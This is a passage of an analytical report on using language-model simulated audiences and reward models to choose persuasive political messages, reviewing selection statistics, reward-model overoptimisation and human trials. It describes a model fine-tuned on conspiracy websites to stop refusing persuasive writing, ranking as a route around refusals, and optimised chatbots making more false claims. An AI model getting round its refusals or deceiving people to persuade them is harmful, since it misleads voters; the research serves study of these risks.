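The presidential ads, whose average effect was 0.85 points, show how large the error can be. If a campaign tests ten such ads on 717 people each, the highest measured effect will be about 2.1 points on average, while the true effect of that ad will be about 1.07. The winner will appear about 150 per cent better than the average ad when it is only about 25 per cent better. A company that sells tests or simulations and reports its winners' measured effects as results would therefore exaggerate their value without falsifying any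 data.

Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction that pulls each estimate towards the average, with noisier estimates pulled more strongly. In this example, the campaign subtracts the average from the winner's score, multiplies the difference by ρ² (0.17), and adds the average back. The correction changes the forecast, and it can also change the winner if the messages had different numbers of viewers. With the same μ, τ and s, an ad that scored 3 points with 200 viewers has an expected true effect of 0.97 points, lower than the 1.27 points for an ad that scored 2 points with 2,000 viewers.

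A simulator's winning score has the same problem, but it is harder to notice. If the language model consistently overrates warm messages, a larger panel narrows the margin of error but doesn't remove that bias. Ashokkumar's team found that GPT-4 generally overestimates effects, which would inflate the score further.

### Drafts that are too alike

The formula assumes independent messages, but a language model's rewrites of one text may differ much less than finished ads do. If the rewrites have half the spread, the gain from choosing among ten with an accuracy of 0.4 falls from 31 to 16 per cent. Generating more drafts of the same kind barely helps, because m(K) grows slowly. Asking the model for different arguments would help more, provided the average draft does not get worse.

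### Repeated rewriting

A campaign can also repeatedly rewrite the winning message and test the new versions. The formula does not cover this, because each round creates a new pool of drafts based on the last winner. In theory, the gains are far larger. Fifty drafts tested in a single batch, ranked with an accuracy of 0.4, yield a gain of 46 per cent. Fifty drafts tested in five rounds of ten would yield a total gain of 157 per cent if every round added 31 per cent of the original average.

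That total depends on three generous assumptions: that the rewrites keep all of their parent's advantage, that they differ from one another as much as the first drafts did, and that the simulator remains equally accurate. The third is the most doubtful, because each round selects for whatever the simulator overrates, and the next round starts from a text that already contains it.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in a related setting in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They studied reward models, which predict how much people would like a language model's answers. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements and selected answers that the small models scored highly. As they selected harder, the large model's score for the chosen answers first rose and then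 fell.

When they picked the best of n answers, the true score followed the formula

true gain = d × (α − β × d)

where d measures how far the selected answers depart from the language model's usual ones, and α and β are constants fitted to each scorer. For the best of n answers, d equals √(ln n − (n−1)/n). The first part, α × d, grows with n in almost exact proportion to m(K), so it behaves like the selection formula. The second part is a loss that the selection formula leaves out. The true gain peaks when d reaches α/(2β), and selecting harder after that does harm.

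Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to text unlike the examples the scorer was trained on. If longer answers were usually better in those examples, the scorer may keep rewarding length after the extra words have stopped helping. A persuasion simulator could do the same with statistics or emotional appeals. Ordinary noise can't explain the fall, because under the simple noise model a higher score always means a higher expected true value, though by less than the score suggests. The fall occurred even when the researchers picked from a single large batch, so the bottom row of the table above, for ten thousand messages, is probably too optimistic.

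The same paper also tested reinforcement learning, which changes the language model in small steps that each build on the last, much as repeated rewriting changes a message. This moved the answers much further from the originals than picking the best of a batch did. It also reached a higher true score before declining, so rewriting may well beat a single batch if the sender stops in time. The sender can't tell when to stop from the simulator's scores, because they keep rising after the true effect has begun to fall.

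How far a sender can go depends on the human data behind the scorer. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, modelled the problem as choosing among random draws from a bell curve with limited feedback. They proved an upper limit:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × the smaller of D and ln(1 + 2pM))

Here σ is the spread of true values, D is the permitted departure from the usual output, M is the number of human comparisons between pairs of texts, and p is the share of texts relevant to the task. The logic resembles that of m(K). M comparisons can cover at most 2M texts, of which about 2pM are relevant. The scorer has no information about the others, so at most it can find the best of those 2pM.

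In these experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters again stood in for people, and the smaller scorers learned from between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. The highest true gain rose roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. A curve based on log M fitted almost as well, so the exact shape is uncertain, but a straight line fitted badly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only about 40 per cent, so a simulator built on far more human data may still improve only modestly. Neither this study nor the earlier one measured persuasion or used people as the final judges, so they support the general pattern but provide no estimate of how much a campaign would gain.

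New human data between rounds would help. Gao and colleagues calculate that if a developer retrains the scorer k times during reinforcement learning, the final true score rises by β × d × log k. They assume that α and β stay the same after each retraining, which they had not tested. A campaign could do the equivalent by showing each round's leading drafts to real respondents and correcting the simulator before rewriting again, but this would bring back some of the cost that simulation was meant to save.

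## Validation studies: how well simulated respondents rank messages

The usefulness of a simulated public depends on how accurately it ranks messages (ρ). Researchers have compared language models with people across hundreds of finished experiments, and several report high correlations. But most of these correlations measure performance on an easier task than the one a campaign faces, which is to find which of ten arguments about the same candidate will move the most people. A campaign gains nothing from learning that an argument about an obscure ballot measure will move more people than one about a presidential candidate.

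### Seventy survey experiments

Ashokkumar's team published the best-known test in *Nature* in 2026. It collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative American samples, with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects. The original researchers had all registered their plans in advance, which makes an archive less likely to fill up with chance results.

GPT-4 received a description of a hypothetical respondent, the material that one group of real participants had seen, and the survey question, and it estimated how the respondent would answer. The team did this for a set of respondents who together resembled the American population. The team then calculated the effects as the original researchers had done with people, by averaging the answers in each experimental group and subtracting one average from another. The model therefore never had to judge which message was the most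 persuasive.

Predicted and actual effects were strongly correlated. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the work by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024 preprint), reports a correlation of 0.85. It used a slightly different archive of 476 effects and 105,165 participants.

Memory of particular results can't explain GPT-4's accuracy. In the preprint, the correlation for unpublished studies, which could not have been in the training data, was 0.90, a little higher than for the whole archive. Correlations were also high in the *Nature* version for studies that had not been published or posted by the time the training data ended. GPT-4 may well have learned from similar experiments, but a campaign could benefit from that too.

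GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of many people, which is a demanding standard because averaging cancels out much of each person's error. According to Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, the team got the best predictions by combining the model's forecasts with human ones. The model and the human forecasters must therefore make partly different mistakes, so a campaign with access to both kinds of forecast should combine them.

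The model was much worse at predicting the size of effects, which it overestimated by about a factor of two. In the preprint, the best correction was to multiply every prediction by 0.56, so a predicted effect of 5 points becomes 2.8. This correction doesn't change the order of the messages. The overestimate matters to a campaign deciding whether to air an ad at all, but not to one that has already bought the airtime and only wants to choose the best ad.

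Models with freely downloadable weights also did well in the *Nature* study. A sender can run such a model on its own computers, where no company can refuse the request or keep a record of it.

### High correlations between unlike experiments

Pooling effects from very different experiments can produce a high correlation even when a simulator cannot rank similar messages. The invented figures below describe two experiments with three messages each.

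| Experiment and message | Predicted effect | True effect |
|---|---|---|
| Presidential candidate, A | 2.2 points | 0.5 points |
| Presidential candidate, B | 2.0 points | 0.8 points |
| Presidential candidate, C | 1.8 points | 1.1 points |
| Unfamiliar ballot measure, D | 20.3 points | 9.5 points |
| Unfamiliar ballot measure, E | 20.0 points | 10.0 points |
| Unfamiliar ballot measure, F | 19.7 points | 10.5 points |

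Across all six messages, the correlation between predicted and measured effects is above 0.99. But within each experiment, the simulator ranks the messages in exactly the reverse order, so either campaign would do better to pick one at random. The correlation is high only because the simulator correctly predicts that people are easier to persuade about an unfamiliar measure than about a famous candidate, which doesn't help either campaign choose a message.

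The real archive also mixes very different experiments. A correlation of 0.85 leaves about 53 per cent of the standard deviation in measured effects unexplained (√(1 − 0.85²) = 0.53), and in the preprint the unexplained part was 5.3 points. The measured effects must therefore have had a standard deviation of roughly 10 points. The 2020 presidential ads in the Swayable archive had a spread of true effects (τ) of 0.34 points, about a thirtieth of that. The 70 experiments supplied only about seven effects each, so most of the comparisons behind the correlation are between experiments rather than within them.

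Such forecasts would still be useful to a researcher deciding which of several unrelated projects to fund. But the correlation of 0.85 is not an estimate of ρ, and using it in the selection formula would badly overstate what a campaign can gain.

### From prediction errors to ranking accuracy

We can roughly estimate ρ for similar messages from the preprint's prediction errors. After the correction for exaggeration, the typical gap between predicted and measured effects was 5.3 points. Sampling error in the human experiments was about 3.1 points. The squares of independent errors add, so the simulator's own error was about √(5.3² − 3.1²), or 4.3 points.

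Suppose that GPT-4 makes a fresh, unrelated error of this size on every message. Its ranking accuracy would then be

ρ = τ / √(τ² + 4.3²)

For the 2020 presidential ads, this gives about 0.08. For the 2018 ads, whose τ was 1.42 points, it gives about 0.31. With ten drafts to choose from, the simulator would add about 0.04 points to the survey effect of a 2020 presidential ad and about 0.7 points to that of a 2018 ad.

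These estimates are probably too pessimistic, because many of the simulator's errors affect all the messages in an experiment in the same way. If GPT-4 overestimates how easily opinions on immigration change, it will overrate every immigration message by about the same amount. The same happens if it is wrong about how people use an answer scale. Such errors are included in the 4.3 points but don't change the ranking. The table shows how ρ would rise if a given share of the error variance were common to all the messages in a batch.

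| Share of error variance common to the batch | ρ, presidential ads of 2020 (τ = 0.34) | ρ, ads of 2018 (τ = 1.42) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| 50% | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| 75% | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| 90% | 0.24 | 0.72 |
| 97% | 0.42 | 0.89 |

Swayable's human tests of the presidential ads had an accuracy of about 0.41. A simulator could match that only if nearly all of its error were shared. For the 2018 ads, a simulator could be useful even if much less of its error were shared.

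The errors may also be smaller where the effects are smaller. An error of 4.3 points is plausible in an experiment that moved people by 15 points, but much less plausible in one where every message moved them by about 1. In the extreme case, the error shrinks in proportion to the spread of true effects, and ρ would be about 0.9 for any set of messages, however similar. The preprint's figures are therefore compatible with simulated rankings that are anything from nearly useless to nearly perfect, depending on how the errors vary within a batch.

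There is some reason to think many errors are not shared across drafts. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) examined whether models endorse real political messages that contain known persuasion techniques, with and without instructions to play a partisan. Endorsement varied with the technique as well as the topic. Drafts for one campaign usually have the same topic, so the topic's effect on endorsement cancels out when they are ranked, but they may use different techniques. If a model is unusually likely to endorse messages that use one technique, drafts that use it will rise in the ranking whether or not voters like it.

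Models may also give too much weight to good reasoning. Hullman and colleagues note that in decision tasks from economics, language models often follow the predictions of rational choice theory more closely than people do. A simulated voter with this tendency might prefer the draft with the soundest argument, even if a real voter would stop reading it partway through.

### Megastudies, headlines and false winners

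A megastudy is a large experiment that tests many interventions at once on the same outcome, so it comes much closer to a campaign's choice between drafts than the 70 survey experiments do. Ashokkumar's team assembled a second archive of 15 megastudies with 606 effects, or about 40 each, up from nine megastudies with 346 effects in the preprint. The correlations were lower than in the survey experiments but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

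If differences between experiments had inflated the first result, we would expect a fall. Chance error in the human results may also explain some of it. Matching the experts is less impressive than it sounds, because individual practitioners did poorly when they judged political text messages.

The most direct test for political messages would be to have a simulator score the ads in an archive like Swayable's and compare its scores with the human results within each experiment. For the 292 presidential ads, a simulator with a true ρ of 0.4 would show an observed correlation of only about 0.17, with a margin of error of at least 0.12. That is just enough to distinguish it from a useless simulator, but not from one half as accurate. The 2018 ads would give a clearer answer because their effects varied more.

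Bickley reports that the model in the *Nature* study was often good at ranking the likely effects of different treatments. In the same study, Ashokkumar's team examined a harmful use by testing whether GPT-4 could recognise social media posts likely to lower people's intention to get vaccinated against COVID. Bickley reports that a model that refuses to write such posts may still help identify the most effective ones in an existing set, and therefore argues that safeguards should cover ranking as well as writing.

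Headline tests measure real behaviour rather than survey answers, and here the simulation underestimated effects instead of overestimating them. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* describes a test using thousands of experiments in which a website showed different visitors different headlines for the same story. GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, predicted the share of readers who would click on each headline. The effect estimated from its predictions was only 39 per cent of the effect the headlines had on people.

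The correction that works for GPT-4's survey predictions would make these predictions worse. They needed to be multiplied by about 2.6, so multiplying them by 0.56 would leave them at about 22 per cent of the true effect. A user who moves a simulator to a new setting can't reuse the old correction, and a covert sender has no human data from which to work out a new one.

The 39 per cent average doesn't measure how well the model ranked the headlines. The model could have put them all in the right order but made every difference too small. It could also have predicted differences of the right size but picked the wrong headline about three times in ten, because the mistakes would cancel part of the correct predictions. A campaign would much prefer the first kind of simulator.

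Simulations can also produce significant effects where human experiments found none. Cui and colleagues had language models repeat more than 150 published experiments in psychology and management. Hullman and colleagues report that the models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81 per cent of the main effects. But up to 83 per cent of the effects that were not significant among people were significant in the simulation. Across the experiments, the correlation between simulated and human effects was only about 0.5.

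If a campaign has ten equally good drafts, such a simulator will usually still produce a clear winner. Sending that draft does no harm, since it is as good as the others. But the result can do harm if the campaign believes it and pays to replace its existing ads, or drops a human test that would have shown the drafts were equally good.

### Predicting field experiments

Almost all of this evidence concerns surveys. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) instead uses 276 field experiments from leading economics journals, on subjects such as job discrimination, school incentives and household finance. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus extracted each experiment's design and conclusions, then wrote two alternatives to each conclusion, one reversing it and one stating that there was no relationship. If the real finding was that housing vouchers reduce employment,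 the alternatives were that vouchers increase it and that they are unrelated to it. An OpenAI model then received the design and the three options in random order and had to pick the true one.

A manual check removed 377 conclusions that were incomprehensible or did not appear in the original papers, leaving 1,261. The table gives the percentage that each model identified correctly, first when asked a plain question and then when told to think through the deciding factors before answering.

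| Model | Plain question | With reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61% | 68% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 66% | 76% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 78% |

Random guessing among the three options would be right 33 per cent of the time. But published papers mostly report an effect, and a model that never chose "no relationship" would get about half of those right by guessing between the other two options. The best result is still well above that.

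The test covers only the direction of an effect. Chen, Hu and Lu removed the figures from 86 conclusions, so that "increases income by 30%" became "increases income". Direction is easy for a campaign to predict, because it writes every draft to push voters the same way. An accuracy of 78 per cent at predicting direction is compatible with any value of ρ among ten drafts whose effects all have the same direction.

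The check against memorisation is also weaker than it looks. GPT-4o was most accurate on papers published in 2024, after its training data ended in October 2023, but economists often circulate drafts for years before publication. The training data could have included drafts of the 2024 papers or news stories about them.

Chen, Hu and Lu put each question to the model 20 times. It was right nearly every time on 71 per cent of the conclusions and wrong nearly every time on 18 per cent. Because these errors are consistent, repeating the questions or adding more simulated respondents would not remove them. They also tested whether sensitive subjects, such as ethnicity and ethical dilemmas, explained the errors. Some of these subjects did affect accuracy, but all the topics and their emotional tone together explained less than 8 per cent of the variation in it. A user would therefore have little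 idea beforehand which conclusions the model would consistently get wrong.

### Training a simulator on past experiments

The models discussed so far were all general-purpose and had not been trained to simulate respondents. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) further trained two small open models on the answers of 400,491 people in 210 experiments. Each training example paired a participant's demographic profile, the material they saw and a question with their actual answer. The experiments came from a US National Science Foundation programme that runs studies on nationally representative samples.

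After training, the better model matched the distribution of human answers 26 per cent more closely than before on experiments it had never seen, and 13 per cent more closely than the much larger GPT-4o. When it had trained on some groups in an experiment and predicted the others, the improvement was 71 per cent.

The measure of success for that second result was the distance between the predicted and real distributions of answers, roughly how far one would have to shift the predicted answers along the scale to turn them into the real ones. A simulator can do well on this measure by learning how people usually answer the question, without learning how the messages affect them. If it has seen the answers of several groups in an experiment, it can predict the next group's answers quite well by assuming that the message makes no difference. The result therefore doesn't show that a campaign could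 test five drafts on people, train the simulator on their answers and use it to predict the effects of the next fifty.

This is a serious problem because typical persuasive effects are small. On a scale from 0 to 1, random answers were about 0.2 away from the human ones, and the best achievable distance, given the chance variation in the human data, was about 0.1. The average presidential ad's effect of 0.85 points is only 0.0085 on the same scale, so a model could miss it and its score would hardly change. The measure is therefore too coarse to show whether training improves the ranking of similar messages, though Kolluri and colleagues had good reasons for choosing it, since every statistic in an experiment depends on the distribution of answers.

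A private company could train a model directly on people's responses to political ads. Swayable's archive of candidate ads alone covers more people than Kolluri and colleagues had, and all of them answered after seeing a political ad or a placebo. The company could also reward the model for predicting the difference in support between ads instead of the general level of support. The improvement might still be small, since Aouad and colleagues found only modest gains from far more human data, and a model might predict responses accurately for the last campaign but not the current one.

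### Digital twins and richer profiles

Another way to improve a simulated public is to fill it with digital twins of particular people. Hullman and colleagues describe two large projects that report high accuracy. Park and colleagues built twins from in-depth interviews with 1,000 people. The twins predicted these people's answers to a long-running American social survey 85 per cent as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. In a study of 2,058 people, Toubia and colleagues report a figure of 88 per cent for a set of economic experiments.

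Scores like these are easy to misread unless they are compared with those of a simulator given little or no information about each person. If 80 per cent of people answer yes to a question, and people repeat their own answer 90 per cent of the time, a model that always answers yes is right in 80 per cent of cases and scores 89 per cent (80 divided by 90). That matches the twins' score, though the model uses no information about individuals. Real surveys contain harder questions, and the twins surely capture something about individuals, but the score alone doesn't show how much.

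Later work on digital twins is less favourable. In *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, Gupta (2026) reports a study in which twins did not yet reproduce the views of the people they were modelled on. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes five distortions as systematic, meaning that a larger panel of twins would not average them out.

A twin that predicted a person's opinions perfectly might still be useless for ranking messages. Most twin studies test whether a twin can predict, for example, that a voter rates a candidate at 62 out of 100, but ranking messages requires predicting whether a particular ad will raise that rating to 63. A campaign choosing one message to send to everybody also needs to predict only the average change, and twins that simulate individuals rather poorly can still produce an accurate average.

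Individual accuracy does pay off when a campaign combines simulated respondents with real ones. Hullman and colleagues call this statistical calibration, and in its simplest form it works as follows:

estimate = average simulated answer in a large sample + average of (human − simulated) in a small one

A campaign might show a draft to 500 real people, simulate the answers of those same 500, and simulate 10,000 more. Comparing the real and simulated answers of the 500 shows how far off the simulator is, and the campaign can correct for that error. A biased simulator then doesn't bias the result, provided that the 500 are a fair sample of the same population. The benefit depends on how well the simulator predicts individual answers. If simulated and real answers have a correlation of 0.5, the 500 respondents would give at most the precision of about 670. Hullman and colleagues warn that the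 gains may be modest because people's answers vary so much. Swayable's tests already use party and ideology to reduce this variation, so campaigns already have part of the gain.

*Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* similarly reports that, in existing evaluations, simulated answers sometimes approximate human behaviour but are unreliable. It focuses on methods that do not replace people with the model's predictions.

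### Whether newer models will settle the matter

When the Pew Research Center tested simulated samples in September 2026, they still reproduced American public opinion poorly, according to *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026). Among other faults, they portrayed some opinions as nearly universal when real people were more divided. In July 2025, Stanford HAI's *Social Science Moves In Silico* had reported that the researcher Anthis thought one more year of work could bring substantial improvements if others joined in.

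Pew's result is stronger evidence against simulated opinion polls than against simulated message tests. A simulator can get the level of support for a policy wrong by 15 points in every group and still predict correctly which argument raises it most, because the error cancels out when the groups are compared. But near-unanimous answers are a problem for message tests too. If 98 per cent of simulated respondents already agree with a policy, hardly any are left to persuade, and all the drafts will look equally weak.

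The field-experiment table gives mixed evidence on how fast models are improving. Chen, Hu and Lu conclude that gains are shrinking. When the models reasoned before answering, the gains did shrink, from 8 points between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo to 2 points between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. But with the plain question, the gains grew from 5 points to 9. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and all three are old. GPT-4, which produced the main results in *Nature*, came out in 2023, and the models of late 2026 are far more capable at almost everything researchers have measured.

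Whether that capability carries over to ranking messages depends on what limits the accuracy. A better reasoner should do better if GPT-4 failed because it reasoned badly about people. But if the answer depends on what voters heard last week, or on small quirks of wording that no text explains, more intelligence won't help much without fresh human data. It is discouraging that pooled experts, who are also intelligent, did no better than GPT-4 on the megastudies. But a model can read the results of every published persuasion experiment, which no expert has done.

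Validation studies can also become outdated. Bickley points out that companies can change or withdraw a model without notice. A campaign may then rely on a study of a simulator that no longer exists, and a newer model may make different errors or need a different correction for exaggerated effects.

### Differences between groups of voters

Simulating audiences is harder for microtargeting than for choosing one message for everyone, because the simulator has to predict interactions, where a message works better on one group than on another. In Cui and colleagues' replications, GPT-4 recovered 76 per cent of main effects but only 47 per cent of interactions, according to *The AI interviewer*. The original experiments may explain part of this gap. When researchers split a sample into two equal groups, chance error in the difference between the groups' effects is twice as large as in the overall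 effect, so some of the published interactions were probably flukes that a simulator should not reproduce.

Smith reports that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups. A model prompted to answer as a young Black woman or an elderly white farmer has little other information about the person, so it may produce a caricature. Kolluri and colleagues cite earlier work that found seemingly the opposite mistake, with models understating the variation across groups. Which mistake occurs may depend on the model and the question. The training Kolluri and colleagues used reduced one measure of demographic bias by only 10.6 per cent.

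Exaggerating differences between groups is the more harmful error for a campaign that wants to tailor its messages. Suppose message A beats message B by half a point among both men and women. A simulator that inflates differences between the sexes might put A 4 points ahead among women and B 2 points ahead among men. The campaign would then send B to the men and lose half a point among them, or a quarter of a point across the whole audience, so it would have done better without profiles. And because the simulated gains from tailoring would be large, the campaign would probably conclude that the profiles were working.

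Accuracy is also uneven. Ashokkumar's team found that GPT-4 predicted effects broadly well across demographic groups, but Bickley notes some differences in accuracy that favour white and Republican samples. This would matter most when a campaign writes for minority voters, whose reactions its staff may also find hard to predict. A good simulator would have been useful for the 2016 leaflet in North Carolina that divided Black and white voters.

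## Experiments that optimise messages and then test them on people

The selection formula is useful only if you know how accurately a simulated public ranks a campaign's own drafts, which nobody yet knows. A randomised trial doesn't need that number, because it measures the uplift directly. It compares messages chosen by a predictor, or written by a model trained with one, against unoptimised messages from the same source. A few teams have run such trials in political persuasion and advertising, using predictors trained on human behaviour. Nobody appears to have published a trial in which a simulated public alone chose the messages.

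### A reward model for political conversations

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these trials. Between December 2024 and May 2025, British adults talked with one of 19 language models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. The three experiments produced 76,977 responses from 42,357 people, because some took part more than once. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. A control group talked with a model about a non-political topic, such as dogs or office work.

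Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations from the first experiment to train GPT-4o to predict a participant's final attitude from the conversation up to any given turn. In the next two experiments, the chatbot drafted 12 or 20 replies at every turn, and the participant saw only the reply that this reward model scored highest. Other participants talked with the same chatbot without any selection, so the comparison separates the effect of selection from how well the AI writes.

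The table gives the gains in points, with the effect that each one adds to.

| Change to the chatbot | Effect without the change | Extra effect | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, open models | 7.3 | 2.32 | 32% |
| Reward model, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.63 | 6% |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.29 | 27% |
| Personal details about the participant | 8.5 | 0.43 | 5% |
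| Ten times the computing power in training (projected) | 10.6 | 1.59 | 15% |

The article's best-known figure, a gain of up to 51 per cent from post-training (extra training after a model has learned general language), matches the result for the smallest optimised model. In the preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues report that the reward model raised the persuasive effect of a small version of Llama, Meta's open model, from about 6 points to about 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is much larger and more expensive.

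Commercial models gained far less than open models from the reward model. It made no measurable difference to them in the second experiment (−0.08 points) and added 0.80 points in the third. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial models write more uniform replies, which gives the reward model less variation to select from. With optimisation, the open models reached about 9.6 points, roughly the same as the commercial models without it.

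The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, because of changes that OpenAI has not described. A campaign could have gained more persuasiveness by switching to the newer version than by building a reward model.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tried a second kind of training, teaching the open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This added only 0.26 points, which was not statistically significant. A likely reason is that many of the largest changes happened by chance, so imitating those conversations taught the models little about persuasion.

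The 27 per cent gain from prompting also came from tests on people. Each chatbot had one of eight sets of instructions. The set that told it to lead with facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two strategies that researchers regard well did worse than the plain instruction: moral reframing, which ties the argument to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which starts by drawing out the listener's views. A campaign that chose its strategy from theory could easily have made its chatbot less persuasive.

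Personalisation added little with any of the methods tested. Across all methods the gain was 0.43 points (interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no single method added more than 1 point. In the most elaborate method, the reward model was given each participant's age, party, ideology and reasons for their view, and had been trained on conversations with the same kinds of detail.

### What the optimised chatbots did differently

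The more persuasive versions of the chatbots usually made more factual claims. Across the eight sets of instructions, each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. But the reward model added only 1.15 claims per conversation to the open models. If the same rate applies, those claims account for about 0.35 of the 2.32-point gain, so the reward model must have rewarded other things too.

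Claims became less accurate as persuasion increased. A language model with web search rated 81 per cent of claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers. In the open models, the reward model lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The instructions to use facts reduced accuracy more. With them, 62 per cent of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under the other instructions.

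The false claims may not have contributed to the persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues told the largest Llama model to use made-up information, and its effect was 0.73 points smaller than with the honest version of the instructions, a difference that could be due to chance. But the test was weak, because telling the model to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points. A chatbot that has to supply many facts may make false claims because it runs out of true ones.

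To estimate the combined effect of every method, the researchers used a statistical model to predict which conditions would work best, then checked the actual results of the 500 conversations with the highest predictions. These conversations moved people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. About 30 per cent of the claims in them were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average.

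This work relied on real people rather than a simulated public. The reward model was a language model trained on the effects of real conversations, and the researchers then tested it on people from the same recruitment site, with the same questions and largely the same issues. An untrained simulator lacks these advantages. At the $2.39 per person that Chen and colleagues give for that site, 56,283 conversations would cost about $135,000, which a national campaign could afford but a covert operation would have trouble hiding.

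It is also unclear how long the gains last. In the first experiment, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, but that experiment came before the optimisation. If the 6 per cent gain for commercial models held fully in the field, Chen and colleagues' cost per persuaded voter through a plain Meta ad would fall from $74 to about $70. The 32 per cent gain for open models would lower it to $56, if those models started from the same cost.

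### A smaller trial with different results

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues published a second trial on people in October 2026, in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*. Its results for the training methods are almost the reverse of the first trial's. They started with a small Llama model that a developer had altered to refuse fewer requests. It still refused to write more persuasive text, so they first trained it on pages from conspiracy websites, which stopped the refusals. They then trained it on a collection of persuasive arguments. In the last stage, preference optimisation, the model learned from pairs of arguments for the same claim, one of which had changed readers' ratings more than the other.

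The researchers randomly assigned 835 Americans to read texts on ten divisive issues from one of these three versions, from GPT-4, or from a neutral source. Training on persuasive arguments added 0.30 standard deviations to the effect of the conspiracy-trained model. Preference optimisation added 0.03 standard deviations.

The last stage, preference optimisation, is the closest to the reward model in the British trial, because both learn which of several texts people found more convincing. With about 167 people in each group, the margin of error is roughly 0.2 either way, so it could have added almost as much as the stage before it. The gain of 0.30 is measured against a model trained on conspiracy websites, so part of it may be recovery from that training. GPT-4's texts, which Dalmiere and colleagues had personalised, moved readers no more than the neutral text did, although Argyle and colleagues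 measured effects of 2.5 to 4 points for GPT-4, so something about the set-up probably reduced the effects. The much larger British trial is the better guide to the value of optimisation.

### Advertising text trained on clicks

Advertisers have trained text generators on click data for years. The survey *Natural Language Generation for Advertising* (2023) describes a 2020 system that learned to rewrite ads by training on pairs of ads from the same ad group whose click rates differed by more than 10 per cent. Public results from large field trials are much rarer.

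*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that Meta ran on Facebook from February to April 2024. Meta offers advertisers a tool that suggests variations on their ad text. The team collected old ads that had the same image and target audience but different wording, and trained a reward model to predict which wording had the higher click rate. They then trained a language model, AdLlama, to write text that the reward model scored highly. In the trial, Meta gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or an earlier model that had been trained only to imitate good ads.

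Advertisers with AdLlama got a click rate about 6.7 per cent higher, at roughly 3.3 per cent of showings compared with 3.1. The published standard error implies an interval from about 0.7 to 13 per cent, so the true gain could be trivial or twice the estimate. Still, this field result, with real money at stake, shows that a model can learn from past behaviour to write text that changes later behaviour. All the authors work or used to work for Meta, which earns its money from such ads.

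Some of the extra clicks may come from testing more variations on people rather than from better wording. Advertisers chose which suggestions to use, and those with AdLlama created 19.9 variations on average, compared with 16.8 in the other group. Meta's delivery system then shows the best-performing variations more often, so having more variations can increase clicks even if the wording is no better on average.

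Two details of the method matter to anyone building a simulator. Jiang and colleagues also trained a reward model to predict each ad's click rate directly, but it was worse at telling similar texts apart than the model trained on pairs. They also had to penalise AdLlama for length and for drifting too far from its original style. Without the length penalty, it tended to write ads that were too long.

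### Why clicks are not changed beliefs

Jiang and colleagues treat clicks as a stand-in for purchases, which are too rare to train on. Clicks are an even poorer stand-in for political persuasion. At a click rate of 3.3 per cent, about 97 of every 100 showings end without a click, so any persuasion in those showings must come from the text of the ad. A headline that holds back the key fact may draw more clicks but leave the other 97 viewers less informed. The people who click are also often supporters already. A model trained on clicks from fundraising ads would learn what excites a party's donors, which may put off undecided voters. In practice, the voter registration ads drew high engagement but no registrations.

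Most studies of simulated headline and website tests look backwards. They ask whether a simulation can predict the winner of a test that a company has already run, and nobody sees a new message. *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation* (2026) used simulated customers built from real shopping data to predict the direction of 40 such tests, and its best way of questioning them was right 75 to 80 per cent of the time. If each test compared two random draws from a bell curve, the chance of picking the better one would be

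P(correct) = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ) / π

and 75 to 80 per cent would correspond to a ranking accuracy of about 0.7 to 0.8. That would be excellent. But with 40 tests the margin of error is about 13 points, and the figure belongs to the question format that did best on those same tests.

The Upworthy study, *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?*, collects the same number of scores per headline from its panel of ten personas as from its single generic reader, so the panel can't do better just by averaging more scores. The study is only exploratory, because its sample includes headlines whose results the researchers had already examined.

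In *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025), 800 people chose between AI-written and human-written ads and picked the AI's 59 per cent of the time. The experiment did not use a predictor to select the ads or train the AI, so the result reflects the AI's writing and not optimisation. It also measured which ads people liked, not whether the ads persuaded them. Hölbling and colleagues warn that people's ratings of how effective a message is may overstate how much it persuades.

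### Persuaders trained on simulated audiences

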